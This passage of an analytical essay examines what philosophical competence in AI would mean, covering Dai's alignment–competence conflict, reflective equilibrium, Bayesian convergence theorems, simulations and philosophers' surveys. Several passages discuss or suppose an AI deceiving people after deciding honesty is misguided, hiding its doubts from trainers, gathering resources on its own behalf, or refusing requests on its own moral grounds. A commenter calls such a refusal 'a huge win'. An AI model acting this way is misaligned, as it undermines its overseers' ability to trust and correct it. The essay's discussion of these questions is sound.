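Carlsmith doesn't claim these methods are certain to work. His main answer is that people don't have to solve the whole problem at once. They can first build AIs that follow instructions and don't go rogue, then use those AIs to study philosophical reasoning, improve the grading or perhaps create digital copies of human minds. He thinks humanity needs to take the next few steps well, though it has never known the full path.

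This is a good reason not to demand a complete theory of philosophy in advance, but it doesn't fully answer Dai's fear that AIs will become too powerful to stop while they are still bad at philosophy. Someone told Dai that people would notice such incompetence and refuse to hand over power, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. But people can check a proof much more easily than an argument about manipulation. Dai later saw one narrow way to avoid this outcome, in which the AIs themselves might realize that they are bad at philosophy and understand why this is a reason to stop. Dai expects them to lack this insight by default too, though giving it to them may be easier than making them competent at philosophy.

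Another commenter thought that any world where AIs face Carlsmith's dilemma about manipulation is already "absurdly dangerous", and asked whether Carlsmith would prefer a pause in AI development if he thought one possible.

Dai also asked whose philosophy an AI should learn. Philosophers disagree so much, even within one tradition, that much of human philosophy must be wrong. Developers could train an AI in their own tradition, but that would impose it on everyone else. They could also try to reproduce the whole range of human traditions, including their mistakes, or find some compromise between the two. Dai finds none of these options attractive. Another commenter added that the range of human-like philosophies could be enormous, since humans have produced worldviews like that of the Aztecs.

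Carlsmith anticipates the question "whose version of philosophy?", compares it to "aligned to whom?", and allows that different humans might endorse different philosophies even on reflection. In that case, an AI's philosophy is human-like relative to a particular person or group. He could also question whether disagreement proves that somebody is wrong. If there is no correct way to extend "harm" to painless death, two traditions could extend it differently without either making a mistake.

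That works for only some disagreements. Traditions also disagree about whether God exists and whether the mind survives death, and at least some of their answers must be false no matter what anyone endorses. Making the definition relative to a group also restates Dai's problem more than it solves it, because someone still has to choose the group, which might include the pork eater's relatives.

### Whether to build in reflective equilibrium

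Carlsmith says philosophers typically adjust principles and judgments about cases until they reach reflective equilibrium. A commenter appreciated the word "typically" and warned that it could be a mistake to define human-like philosophy partly by this method, citing several philosophers who have criticized the method.

In a 1974 article about the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, Singer argued that if a moral theory follows from self-evident axioms, people should accept it and have no reason to adjust it to fit their judgments about particular cases. Rawls had counted Sidgwick as an early user of reflective equilibrium, because Sidgwick appealed to common-sense morality in defending utilitarianism. Singer replied that Sidgwick did so only to persuade opponents who already trusted common sense, and that his theory rested on axioms.

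According to 金's *シンガーによるロールズの反照的均衡批判*, a Japanese study of Singer's critique of Rawls, Singer's main complaint is that reflective equilibrium treats ethics like the testing of a scientific theory. A theory of the planets has to fit observations of them, but it is less clear that a moral theory has to fit a judgment somebody absorbed from a religion she has since abandoned.

Nye (2015), in *Directly Plausible Principles*, gives a fuller version of the objection. A principle is "directly plausible" if it seems true when considered apart from its implications. Nye wants ethics to rest on the set of principles that seems most directly plausible once people clearly understand them. On this view, judgments about cases can suggest or clarify a principle, but a conflict with such a judgment is never in itself a reason to reject the principle.

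To show why, Nye imagines a slaveholder who thinks it permissible to enslave people of some races. Considering more cases may not help, since the same prejudice will affect his judgment of each one. At first he might boast that his moral sense is finer than an abolitionist's. But Nye expects him to become defensive and start talking about intelligence if someone points out that race amounts to superficial traits, such as skin color and hair texture, that come from having ancestors in a particular place. The slaveholder is then open to Thomas Jefferson's reply that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him the lord of other people.

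The example depends on the slaveholder finding his principle implausible once he sees it plainly. If he didn't, Nye's method would give him no more reason to change his mind than reflective equilibrium would. It can also be hard to tell whether someone is following Nye's advice. When the pork eater thought of newborn babies, she may have been using a case as evidence against her principle, which Nye forbids, or she may have been finding out what "only creatures able to plan for the future" means, which he recommends.

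McMahan is also among the critics, though he gives judgments about cases a larger role. He sketches a *foundationalist* account of moral justification. On such accounts, some moral beliefs are justified directly and the others depend on them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Yet McMahan (2013) is willing to begin an inquiry into abortion with the confident judgment that killing a person is normally worse than killing a mouse. *Moral Intuition, Moral Theory, and Practical Ethics* gives a reason not to start with abortion itself. People may suspect that their views on it reflect a religious upbringing they now reject, or that their feminist sympathies make them overlook the fetus, so they do better to start with related beliefs they are surer of.

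Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that critics can't avoid relying on what seems true to people. Knight argues in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so any justification has to appeal to human judgment at some point. Singer's axioms and Nye's principles are judgments too. A reflector can weigh them along with everything else, and give them more weight than her judgments about cases if they deserve it. Scanlon goes further, holding that the apparent alternatives to reflective equilibrium are illusory.

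If we accept this reply, the method no longer excludes much. Singer has called the wide version "close to vacuous", since any objection to the method becomes one more thing to consider while using it. McPherson, in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, similarly argues that it can't do what philosophers expect of it. Philosophers disagree about whether to trust intuitions, imaginary cases and psychological experiments, and the instruction to bring everything into equilibrium doesn't settle these disagreements.

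A developer gains little by building the method into the definition of competence. A narrow version of the method would exclude Sidgwick's way of doing ethics, which some people endorse after a great deal of reflection, and a very wide version would give an AI almost no guidance. Carlsmith's definition doesn't need the method, because it counts as competent whatever philosophy humans would endorse on reflection.

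But this definition depends on what "on reflection" means. If it means "in reflective equilibrium", the definition again relies on a particular method. If it means "after thinking about it for a long time", a cult member may reflect for years and still endorse the cult's way of reasoning. If it means "after reflecting *well*", we need to know what good reflection is before we can use the definition to say what competence is.

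### The conflict between alignment and competence

Carlsmith notes that philosophy could itself make an AI dangerous. An AI committed to honesty might decide after reflection that honesty is misguided or less important than something else, and start deceiving people. In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* (December 2025), Dai argues that the problem is more general. Training an AI to be certain that it should serve humans may prevent it from becoming good at philosophy.

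Dai thinks a competent reasoner should be unsure which metaethical theory is right, because the arguments for every proposed theory are flawed or inconclusive. On some of these theories, an AI should not always do what humans want. If there is an objective morality, the AI should probably follow it when it conflicts with what humans want. If an agent's real values are instead the ones it would reach through its own reflection, the AI's real values might not match those of any human.

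Suppose an AI thinks there is a 20% chance that an objective morality exists, and a 50% chance that such a morality, if it exists, would forbid what its developer has just asked for. The AI can then be at most 90% sure that complying is right. Training that rewards complete certainty penalizes the AI for the remaining 10% of doubt, even if that doubt is reasonable.

Dai expects the AI to adapt in one of several ways. It might become convinced that there is no objective morality, because that view is easiest to combine with certainty about serving humans. It might express uncertainty about ethics in general but avoid applying that uncertainty to its own values, which would distort its reasoning about what AIs should value. Or it might hide its doubts.

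An AI that kept its doubts and acted on them could be a problem too. Dai thinks a wise human with the same doubts would avoid possible moral catastrophes and gather useful resources until someone had solved moral philosophy. A wise AI would seemingly do the same on its own behalf.

Dale and Saad suggest using evolutionary debunking arguments to examine part of this problem. These arguments hold, roughly, that evolution gave people many of their moral beliefs for reasons unrelated to whether the beliefs are true, and that people should therefore trust them less. They imply that people should change their values drastically, so they could change an AI's values as well. Dale and Saad conclude that an approach to alignment is not a complete solution if it can't handle such arguments. A developer might pass this test by training an AI to ignore the arguments, but the AI's values would then be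 stable because it ignored challenges to them, as a dogmatist does.

The most detailed reply to Dai concerned *corrigible* AI, which lets the people in charge correct it. Dai saw a similar conflict here, because a competent AI would often have to accept correction from less competent humans who were wrong about important matters. A commenter answered that the AI could simply value that relationship with people, however foolish they were. Dai objected that a competent agent would be unsure about any ultimate value, including this one.

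The commenter replied that Dai was confusing what an agent wants with what it believes. An AI could want to be corrigible while very unsure what is objectively good, and even somewhat unsure whether corrigibility is what it really values. It could also be firmly committed to corrigibility without making bad values permanent, because people could still change it.

This shows that a corrigible AI could have moral doubts without contradicting itself, just as a junior doctor can follow a senior colleague's instructions while suspecting that they are mistaken. But training might not produce such an AI, because a developer who rewards an AI for accepting correction may also be rewarding it for believing that the correction is right.

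The same commenter did not think early AIs needed to be certain. If the first very capable AI refused a request because it might be morally wrong, the commenter would call that "a huge win", as long as the AI didn't go on to ruin everything. Someone who had grown up thinking slavery was natural would have wanted AI to preserve it, which is a reason not to build AIs that simply echo their developers' values.

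In another reply, on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, a commenter questioned whether one AI has to do everything. Some systems could do philosophical research without any sense of themselves as agents who might act on it. Others could use the results to plan on behalf of people and institutions, and simple tools could follow instructions. The commenter wasn't sure whether Dai's conflict would reappear in this arrangement. It probably would to some extent if Carlsmith is right about manipulation. A system that talks to people has to judge for itself what counts as manipulating them, so developers can't confine all the philosophy to a research system that never talks to the public.

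Someone also suggested that an AI might do what is objectively right if objective morality exists and serve humans otherwise. One reply was that if an AI announced it had discovered an inhuman true morality requiring things people think are terrible, its builders must have made a mistake about its metaethics and should build a different AI.

Carlsmith's definition supports this up to a point, since philosophy that humans would reject even after reflection is not human-like. But the developers would judge by what seems terrible to them now, and they might scrap an AI they would have agreed with after enough reflection. So Dai's conflict can also arise on Carlsmith's definition, whenever developers train an AI to be certain of something they would give up on reflection.

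## What is known about when reflection converges

People who expect reasonable reflectors to end up agreeing can appeal to two theorems about probability. Both concern idealized agents who give every claim a probability and revise it by Bayes' rule when they get evidence.

### Merging opinions

Suppose the pork eater and her friend disagree about what share of pigs can learn a certain task. She is 90% confident that 70% of pigs can learn it and 10% confident that only 30% can. Her friend's confidence levels are reversed. They then watch a researcher test one pig after another. For both of them, each success multiplies the odds on the 70% hypothesis by 7/3, and each failure divides the odds by 7/3. Once successes outnumber failures by ten, he is 99.8% confident in the 70% hypothesis and she is even more confident. If that hypothesis is true, reaching that lead takes about 25 pigs on average.

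In 1962, the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result about two agents who start with different probabilities and watch the same stream of data indefinitely. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains, if neither agent rules out anything that the other considers possible, their opinions about the rest of the stream will merge. The largest difference between their probabilities for any claim about the rest of the stream shrinks toward zero as more data arrives.

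The condition is that the agents "agree on what events are possible" (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996, *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*). If the friend had given the first hypothesis zero probability, no number of clever pigs would have persuaded him of it.

Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, argue that this condition assumes a great deal of agreement from the start. Two agents who give a claim probabilities of 99% and 1% may satisfy it, but two who give it one in a million and zero do not. When there are infinitely many possibilities, as with endless sequences of observations, agents have to give some of them zero probability, and they may choose different ones. The theorem also shows only that each agent should be certain, by its own probabilities, that opinions will merge, and those probabilities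 could be wrong.

The theorem also requires that the evidence eventually settle everything the agents have opinions about, and moral questions don't meet this condition. Testing more pigs will settle how many can learn the task. But someone who thinks insects count morally and someone who thinks they don't may expect the same observations, so no observation would favor either view. They could agree on how every insect will behave and still disagree on whether its suffering matters.

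The agents in the theorem also see everything that follows from their beliefs. The pork eater changed her principle only when she noticed what it implied about newborn babies, and a lot of philosophy consists of noticing such implications. If there are no moral facts, two reflectors could also agree about every fact and still want different things.

Over any realistic period, reflectors get only a limited amount of evidence, and learning the same evidence can move their opinions further apart. In one of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, two polling experts give a party a 42% and a 58% chance of winning an election. After both learn who won each party's primary, their estimates move to 33% and 67%, because the first expert thinks the party picked its weaker candidate and the second thinks it picked its stronger one.

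Another of their examples uses a coin toss, but the same arithmetic works for moral authority. Suppose the pork eater and her friend are both 50% confident that eating pigs is wrong. She believes a certain religious teacher has a 90% chance of being right about such questions, and he believes the chance is 10%. When they learn that the teacher condemns eating pigs, her confidence rises to 90% and his falls to 10%, though both have reasoned perfectly.

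Nielsen and Stewart also consider unlimited evidence under a slightly weaker condition than the one in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. The agents must then be certain that they will either reach consensus or polarize, but need not be certain of consensus.

### When talking leads to agreement

The second theorem, which Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree*, is that two people who started with the same prior must give a claim the same probability if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge, even if they have quite different information. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

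A card game adapted from one of Aumann's examples shows how this works. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Ann and Bob each estimate the probability that it is a 1 or a 4. Ann learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Bob learns only whether it is a 4.

Suppose the card is a 1. Ann knows that it is a 1 or a 2, so she says 50%. Bob knows that it is a 1, 2 or 3, so he says 33%. Ann already knew that the card wasn't a 4, so his answer doesn't change hers. But if the card had been a 3, she would have learned from his answer that it wasn't a 4, and her probability would have dropped to zero. Since her probability stays at 50%, Bob can rule out the 3, and he moves to 50% too.

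Bob changes his mind because Ann's probability reflects information he lacks. The pork eater and her friend have read the same books and heard each other's arguments, so they have little information left to exchange. If they still disagree, the most likely explanation may be that they started with different priors. Aumann observed that reconciling probabilities makes sense as a way of exchanging information, but not if the differences are "innate".

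The economist John Harsanyi thought rationality required people who had always had the same information to assign the same probabilities. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree. This might count against Harsanyi, or it might mean that each suspects the other of some systematic bias, as moral opponents frequently do.

### Simulated reflectors

Neither theorem describes the search for reflective equilibrium, in which a reflector may get no new evidence. Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun published a computer model of this process in 2021. Freivogel (2023) used it in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* to test whether reflectors with different starting points converge.

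A simulated reflector has a set of commitments, which are the sentences it accepts, and a theory, which is a set of principles meant to account for them. Fixed arguments determine which sentences follow from which. The model gives each combination of theory and commitments a score. With the weights that Freivogel mainly used, this is:

score = 0.55 × account + 0.35 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

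*Account* is how well the theory's implications match the commitments. *Systematicity* is higher for theories with few principles that imply a lot. *Faithfulness* is how close the commitments are to the reflector's initial ones. The reflector chooses the best theory for its commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats this until nothing changes. According to DebateLab@KIT's *computational philosophy projects*, the model's developers proved that every run must reach such a stable point.

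In one example, a reflector starts with three judgments: a judge must not frame an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages, a bystander may turn a trolley away from five people toward one, and nobody may push a man in front of a trolley to save five. The reflector then adopts the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. This principle implies the first and third judgments but contradicts the second, so the reflector decides that the bystander may not turn the trolley after all.

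For the main test, Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of arguments connecting seven sentences, and assigned two reflectors with different random commitments to each set. About half of the 26,000 reflectors reached a *full* equilibrium, meaning that no other combination scored higher and that the theory implied exactly what the reflector accepted. The results below cover only the reflectors that did.

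Of the reflectors that reached a full equilibrium, 77% could reach only one. The others could reach several from the same starting point, because they sometimes had to choose at random between equally good options. When each reflector in a pair could reach only one equilibrium, the two equilibria were the same in 27% of cases (648 of 2,444).

Other pairs moved closer without agreeing completely. Freivogel calls two sets of commitments compatible if someone could accept both without contradiction, given the arguments. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% before reflection to 31% after it. Reflection made 27% of the incompatible pairs compatible, but made 17% of the compatible pairs incompatible.

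The results depended on the weights:

| Weight on systematicity | Same equilibrium | Compatible at start | Compatible at end | Median number of equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 34% | 18% | 57% | 16 |
| 0.35 | 27% | 7% | 31% | 22 |
| 0.10 | 15% | 13% | 23% | 55 |

The last column comes from a separate test, in which Freivogel tried every possible starting point for 30 sets of arguments. The other weights also varied, and the bottom row gives far more weight to faithfulness than the other two. Freivogel's explanation is still plausible. Reflectors who insist on systematic theories have fewer theories to choose from, so they are more likely to choose the same one. But a shared preference for systematic theories would make reflectors converge whether or not such theories tend to be true.

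The separate test counts against the objection that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. Each set of arguments allowed 2,186 starting points. With the main weights, typically about 870 of these led to a full equilibrium, and they reached only 22 different equilibria. Reflection therefore ruled out most combinations of views, but it did not settle any of the seven sentences, since for each one at least one equilibrium included it and at least one included its negation.

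Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, reached a less optimistic result with a different model. Ten reflectors classify 32 cases one at a time. Each case has five features, each present or absent, and a principle consists of a central case and a limit on how much other cases may differ from it. Some cases come with an intuition, and if it conflicts with the reflector's principle, the reflector may ignore the intuition, postpone the case, choose a new central case or change the limit.

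Every reflector always reaches an equilibrium. But when ten reflectors started with different principles, they reached close to ten different equilibria. Starting with the same principle helped, but they still tended to drift apart. They drifted further when they had more intuitions, because each conflict was another chance to revise the principle differently. They came close to a shared equilibrium only if they also considered the cases in the same order, resolved conflicts in similar ways, and agreed on which features mattered most. Intuitions that all tracked one essential feature helped only if no more than about a tenth of the cases came with an intuition.

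The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Baumgaertner and Lassiter count only identical equilibria as convergence, and these were also uncommon in Freivogel's simulations. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's reflectors also never reverse a classification, so a chance classification early on becomes permanent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of cases influences real philosophers too, but philosophers can reconsider their earlier judgments.

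Both models are very simple. Freivogel's uses seven sentences, while an earlier attempt to apply reflective equilibrium to a real question involved more than a hundred elements, and Freivogel expects larger problems to have more possible end points. A later report from the same research project, *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (2024), tests four versions of the model under a wide range of conditions and still identifies important gaps in what is known about it. The reflectors in Freivogel's simulations, and in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's, never talk to each other, though talking might bring them together or drive them further apart.

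### Professional philosophers

Philosophers talk to each other, but surveys show that they still disagree widely. In Bourget and Chalmers's 2009 survey, only one view, that there is an external world we can know about, had the support of more than 80% of respondents. On 23 of the 30 questions, the most popular view had less than 60% support.

Bourget and Chalmers ran a larger survey in 2020, and 1,785 philosophers completed it. The table shows the percentages who accepted or leaned toward each view. The figures for approaches to ethics overlap because respondents could choose more than one.

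| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| What may people ordinarily eat? | Meat and other animal products 48%, animal products but not meat 27%, neither 18% |
| Which approach to ethics is right? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| Are there objective moral facts? | Yes 62%, no 26% |
| Should one turn a trolley from five people toward one? | Yes 63%, no 13% |
| Should one push a man off a bridge to save five? | No 56%, yes 22% |

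The pork eater would therefore find many philosophers who agreed with her, whatever she decided. Philosophers are also divided on insects, since about a third of respondents accepted that flies are conscious.

To see whether views had changed, Bourget and Chalmers compared similar groups of departments in 2009 and 2020. They measured each view's "swing", the change in its share of respondents relative to the average for all answers to that question. The largest swing was 7.5 percentage points, away from the view that the standards for knowing something are the same in every context, and the tenth largest was about 3 points. Some of the largest swings were toward a majority view, for example on free will, but others were toward a minority view, such as that one should not turn the trolley, so philosophers were not generally converging on the leading answers.

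Among people who took part in both surveys, most swings were under 2 points. Bourget and Chalmers think this fits the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds. But a swing is a net figure, so if ten philosophers gave up consequentialism and ten others adopted it, the swing would be zero. So the surveys are better evidence that philosophers did not converge as a group than that individuals had stopped changing their views.

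Chalmers argues in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014) that philosophers have converged on the truth about their big questions much less than scientists have on theirs. He compares the 23 problems that the mathematician David Hilbert set out in 1900 with the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). By Chalmers's count, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of Hilbert's problems and partly solved seven more. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Russell's book.

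He thinks this is because philosophers can usually reject an argument's premises without giving up much. Scientists and mathematicians can derive surprising conclusions from observations and axioms that nearly everyone accepts, but premises that nearly all philosophers accept seldom lead to a positive answer to a big question. A utilitarian who faces the trolley objection can deny that pushing is wrong or develop a version of the theory that forbids it, so objections tend to produce more sophisticated disagreement.

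Philosophers agree more readily that a specific theory is false than that one is true. Gettier's cases persuaded most of them that knowledge is not just justified true belief, but they still disagree about what it is. Freivogel's simulated reflectors similarly discarded most combinations of views but kept both answers to every question.

Chalmers thinks the ablest philosophers disagree on the big questions about as much as other philosophers do. Even if specialists in a subject did agree more, their expertise might not be the reason, because their views might have led them to specialize in it. For example, people who already believe in God may be more likely to study the philosophy of religion.

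*Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) says that philosophers still have not converged on the big questions, despite a long-term rise in publications, but it names Daniel Stoljar, Bryan Frances and Herman Cappelen as more optimistic. Stoljar thinks philosophers agree more than they appear to. One reason could be that people stop thinking of a question as philosophical once they have settled it. Questions about motion and matter became part of physics, and few philosophers still debate whether all people are morally equal.

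Chalmers accepts some of this. He proposes measuring agreement on the questions that seemed big at the start of a period, so that questions don't drop out once philosophers settle them. He expects philosophy would still lag far behind science by this measure. He also counts better arguments, new ideas and answers to smaller questions as progress. Other philosophers seem to have similarly mixed views. In 2020, 42% said philosophy had made a lot of progress, 47% said a little and 4% said none.

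Many people have changed their minds about moral equality, which is encouraging for those who hope that reflection on values converges. But as Chalmers notes, philosophers' agreement on it reflects a change in society as a whole, so philosophical argument may not have been the main cause.

Academic philosophy is also an imperfect test of whether reflection on values converges. Philosophers advance their careers partly by defending new positions, which gives them a reason to keep disagreeing. They also tend to share a language, training and reading list, which probably makes them agree more than a random group of thoughtful people would. It is hard to tell which effect is larger.

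### Language models

Experiments show that language models' views can settle, drift or change sharply, depending on the task. Kim and colleagues' small model became stable just by consulting its own earlier answers, while Drucker and Mahowald's models never settled on their definitions.

He and colleagues found that models tend to become surer of what they already believe, which suggests that models reflecting separately might move apart, making agreement harder. If their formula, with the average score of 0.103 for contested opinions, applied to two models with beliefs of 0.6 and 0.4 on the same question, the expected gap between them would grow by 10.3% at each step, from 0.20 to about 0.33 after five steps. The study did not test pairs of models this way, and the gap can't grow forever because beliefs are on a scale from 0 to 1.

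Models that argue with each other change their positions, as GPT-5 often did in Geng and colleagues' debates. But a model can change its position and still disagree with its opponent. If the two do end up agreeing, it might be because one was more persuasive or the other gave in more easily.

These experiments mostly measured whether views changed. Testing for endorsed convergence would also require showing the models how they came to agree and checking whether they still accepted the result.

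### Agreement from shared origins

Suppose a developer asks ten AI systems whether insects count morally, and they all say yes. How seriously to take this agreement depends on why they agree.

If the ten are copies of one model with the same instructions, they provide hardly more evidence than one would. Any mistake the model tends to make will appear in all ten answers. Copies also start with the same prior, which is the condition of Aumann's theorem that people find hardest to meet. If they exchange information until they agree, the result may still depend on that prior, and their agreement is no evidence that the prior is good.

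Models from different companies are not copies, but they learn from much of the same text, and developers sometimes train one model on another's answers. Imagine that each model is right about 70% of yes/no questions. On half the questions, all the models repeat a verdict they picked up from a common source, which is right 70% of the time. On the other half, each makes up its own mind. The table shows how likely the models are to be right when they all agree:

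| Models that agree | Fully independent | Common source for half the questions | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 75% | 70% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 71% | 70% |

Each additional independent model makes agreement more convincing, but if the models may be repeating a common source, agreement among ten is weaker evidence than agreement among two. Ten independent models that are each right 70% of the time would all agree on only about 3% of questions, so when ten do agree, they are almost certainly repeating the common source. The calculation also assumes that the models are usually right, and nobody knows how often models or people are right about disputed moral questions.

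Human agreement raises the same problem. People inherited many of their moral reactions from common ancestors and learned others from a common culture. If a hundred people in one village agree that insects don't matter, they may have learned it from the same few teachers. Agreement among people from traditions with little contact would be better evidence, but even they share an evolutionary history, which evolutionary debunking arguments are based on.

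Disagreement among copies of a model can be more informative than agreement. Suppose a developer gives two copies the same books about animals in different orders, and one decides that insects matter morally while the other decides that they don't. The copies started with the same views and learned the same facts, so the difference must come from the order of the books or from chance. At least one copy might well have reached a different conclusion with a different order or different luck, and neither could tell this from its own reasoning alone.

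## The definitions compared in one worked example

A small model illustrates what each skill would do to a reflector's values. Its numbers and rules are arbitrary, so it gives no evidence about how people or AI systems reflect.

Let *w* be the weight that a reflector gives to animal suffering. At 0 she ignores it, and at 1 she cares about it as much as about human suffering. The pork eater starts at 0.8 and her friend at 0.2. These are weights, not credences, so the friend could be certain that 0.2 is right. In each round of reflection they fit their principles and judgments together, which changes *w* to 3*w*² − 2*w*³:

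| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork eater | 0.8 | 0.896 | 0.970 | 0.997 |
| Friend | 0.2 | 0.104 | 0.030 | 0.003 |

We can derive this formula by treating *w* as the share of a reflector's judgments about cases that favor the animal. She reviews each judgment by picking three of her judgments at random and going with the majority. The chance that all three favor the animal is *w*³, and the chance that exactly two do is 3*w*²(1 − *w*). These sum to 3*w*² − 2*w*³. Galam's *Sociophysics* (2008) uses the same formula for elections in which groups of three choose a representative by majority vote, the representatives form new groups of three, and so on. A party with 43% support at the bottom has practically no representatives seven levels up.

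The dividing line is 0.5. A reflector exactly on it stays there, but close to the line any distance from it grows by about half in each round. Two people who start at 0.49 and 0.51 are still only 0.07 apart after three rounds, but after twelve they are at opposite extremes. Someone who saw only the first three rounds might wrongly conclude that the two would stay close. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) warns against this kind of mistake, arguing that people's present agreement on many moral matters is weak evidence that they would agree after long reflection, because they have reflected very little so far.

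A small change to the rule can move the dividing line. Suppose the reflector compares each judgment with four others and settles ties against the animal, because that is how she has always lived. In Galam's version of this rule, the party in power wins ties, and a challenger needs about 77% support at the bottom to take over. A reflector who starts at 0.75 would then end at 0 instead of 1. How to settle ties is a question of method, and two people with the same starting views can end at opposite extremes because they settle ties differently.

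### One skill at a time

The table shows the views the pork eater and her friend end up with if they add one skill to the original rule. In the last two rows, a different rule replaces the original rule. Their views become stable in every case.

| Addition | Pork eater | Friend | Agreement | Endorsed convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | No | No |
| Calibration | 1 | 0 | No | No |
| Staying undecided for longer | 1 | 0 | No | No |
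| Removing an error from the pork eater's starting view | 0 | 0 | Yes | Only if they would accept the result knowing their history |
| Shared anchor of 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Yes | Depends on where the anchor came from |
| Separate anchors of 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | No | No |

A calibrated pork eater can predict at the outset that she will end near 1, and that she would have ended near 0 if she had started below the line. Suppose she also knows that half the people who reflect as she does start above it, for reasons unconnected with the truth. If one of the extremes is right, about half of them will reach it, so she should be only 50% confident in her own endpoint. She can report that confidence accurately while her weight stays at 0.997. To change the weight, she would need a rule for acting on her doubt, such as moving back toward the middle, and calibration doesn't provide one.

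Calibration still matters for endorsement. A reflector has a reason to reject an outcome if she realizes that her starting point decided it, but she would see no need to check for this if she were sure that her arguments had decided it.

Someone who is slow to make up her mind might move only a tenth as far in each round as the original rule would take her. If the friend did this, he would go from 0.2 to 0.190 in the first round instead of to 0.104, and he would need about 48 rounds instead of three to reach 0.003. But he would always move in the same direction as under the original rule, and he could stop only where that rule would have let him stop. Staying undecided therefore gives him more time but doesn't change where he ends up, unless something useful happens in the meantime.

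Suppose the pork eater would have started at a weight of 0.4 if she had not made a conceptual error. She had used "suffering" both for felt pain and for any reaction to injury, so her judgments about mussels counted in the same way as her judgments about pigs. If she finds the error before she starts, her weight falls from 0.4 to 0.352, 0.284 and 0.197, and eventually reaches 0, the same as her friend's. The model doesn't imply that 0 is right. If her friend had started at 0.6 instead, the two would have agreed on 1 while she was confused, and correcting her error would have made them disagree.

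When she finds the error also matters. Suppose removing it always lowers her current weight by 0.4. If she finds it after one round, her weight falls from 0.896 to 0.496, just below the line, and she still ends at 0. If she finds it after two rounds, her weight falls from 0.970 to 0.570, and she returns to 1. By then she has adjusted so many other judgments to fit the mistaken ones that they support her view even without the error. If she had moved only a tenth of the way each time, she could have found the error as late as the eleventh round and still ended at 0. This is the strongest argument for staying undecided, and it depends on her also being good at catching errors.

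### A shared anchor

Some methods pull a reflector toward an anchor, *m*, that lies outside her current views. In this example, *w* becomes 0.7*w* + 0.3*m* in each round. If the pork eater and her friend have the same anchor, the gap between their weights shrinks by 30% per round wherever the anchor is, because *m* cancels when we subtract one weight from the other. A gap of 0.6 falls to 0.6 × 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.017, in ten rounds. If her anchor is 0.6 and his is 0.2, their weights settle 0.4 apart.

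This rule is a simple case of Friedkin and Johnsen's model of social influence, which *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) describes. In the full model, people also average their opinions with one another's, and each person's anchor is traditionally the opinion she started with. According to the tutorial, experiments on small and medium-sized groups support the model. If the pork eater and her friend averaged their weights each round before the anchors pulled them apart, they would end at 0.46 and 0.34. Talking would reduce the lasting gap from 0.4 to 0.12, but further talk would not close it.

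A reflector with an anchor presumably also keeps fitting her judgments together. Suppose both reflectors first apply the original rule and then move 30% of the way to a shared anchor. If the anchor is 0.5, they end at about 0.69 and 0.31, because the pull is too weak to overcome their tendency to side with the majority of their own judgments. The pull would have to exceed a third to bring them together. If the anchor is 0.6, they both end at 0.82. So reflectors who also seek coherence may not agree even if they share an anchor, and if they agree, it may not be on the anchor.

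### Where an anchor could come from

Evidence is the most attractive source. Hegselmann and Krause (2006), in *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour*, model people who exchange opinions while some are also drawn toward the truth. They prove that, under fairly weak conditions, everyone comes to agree on the truth if each person is drawn to it even slightly. Under certain conditions, one truth seeker can lead the whole group to the truth.

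Suppose ten people average all their views in each round, and one of them also moves 30% of the way to the truth. The group's average gets 3% closer each round, so it covers half the distance in about 23 rounds. If that one person were instead a cult leader with a fixed mistake, the group would approach the mistake at the same rate. And as with the theorem on merging opinions, evidence about how much pigs suffer may not show how much weight to give that suffering.

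Seeking coherence might by itself make judgments more accurate. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) connects reflective equilibrium with greater accuracy in language models, in theory and in experiments. The majority-of-three rule suggests how. If 80% of a model's yes/no judgments are right and its mistakes are independent, taking the majority of three raises the share to 89.6%. If only 20% are right, it lowers the share to 10.4%. On this explanation, seeking coherence helps those who are already mostly right. Nobody knows whether people's starting judgments about animals are mostly right, and mistakes that people absorb from one culture are not independent.

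A method's record on checkable questions could also provide an anchor, as in Shulman's competition between AIs. But if two methods tied for first place, and one implied 0.6 and the other 0.2, there would be two anchors.

The remaining candidate is common human psychology, which matters most if competence means doing philosophy in a way humans would endorse. Carlsmith allows that people may differ even in this respect, and Forethought is more pessimistic about the case where there is no objective moral truth. Two people who accept classical utilitarianism would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences contain the most, and what sort of brain or computer produces it most efficiently. Forethought considers shared human preferences far too weak to settle these questions.

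The more open questions there are, the less likely two people are to agree on all of them. Suppose their common psychology leads them to the same answer on any one question 90% of the time. If their values depend on twenty independent questions, they will agree on all twenty only about 12% of the time.

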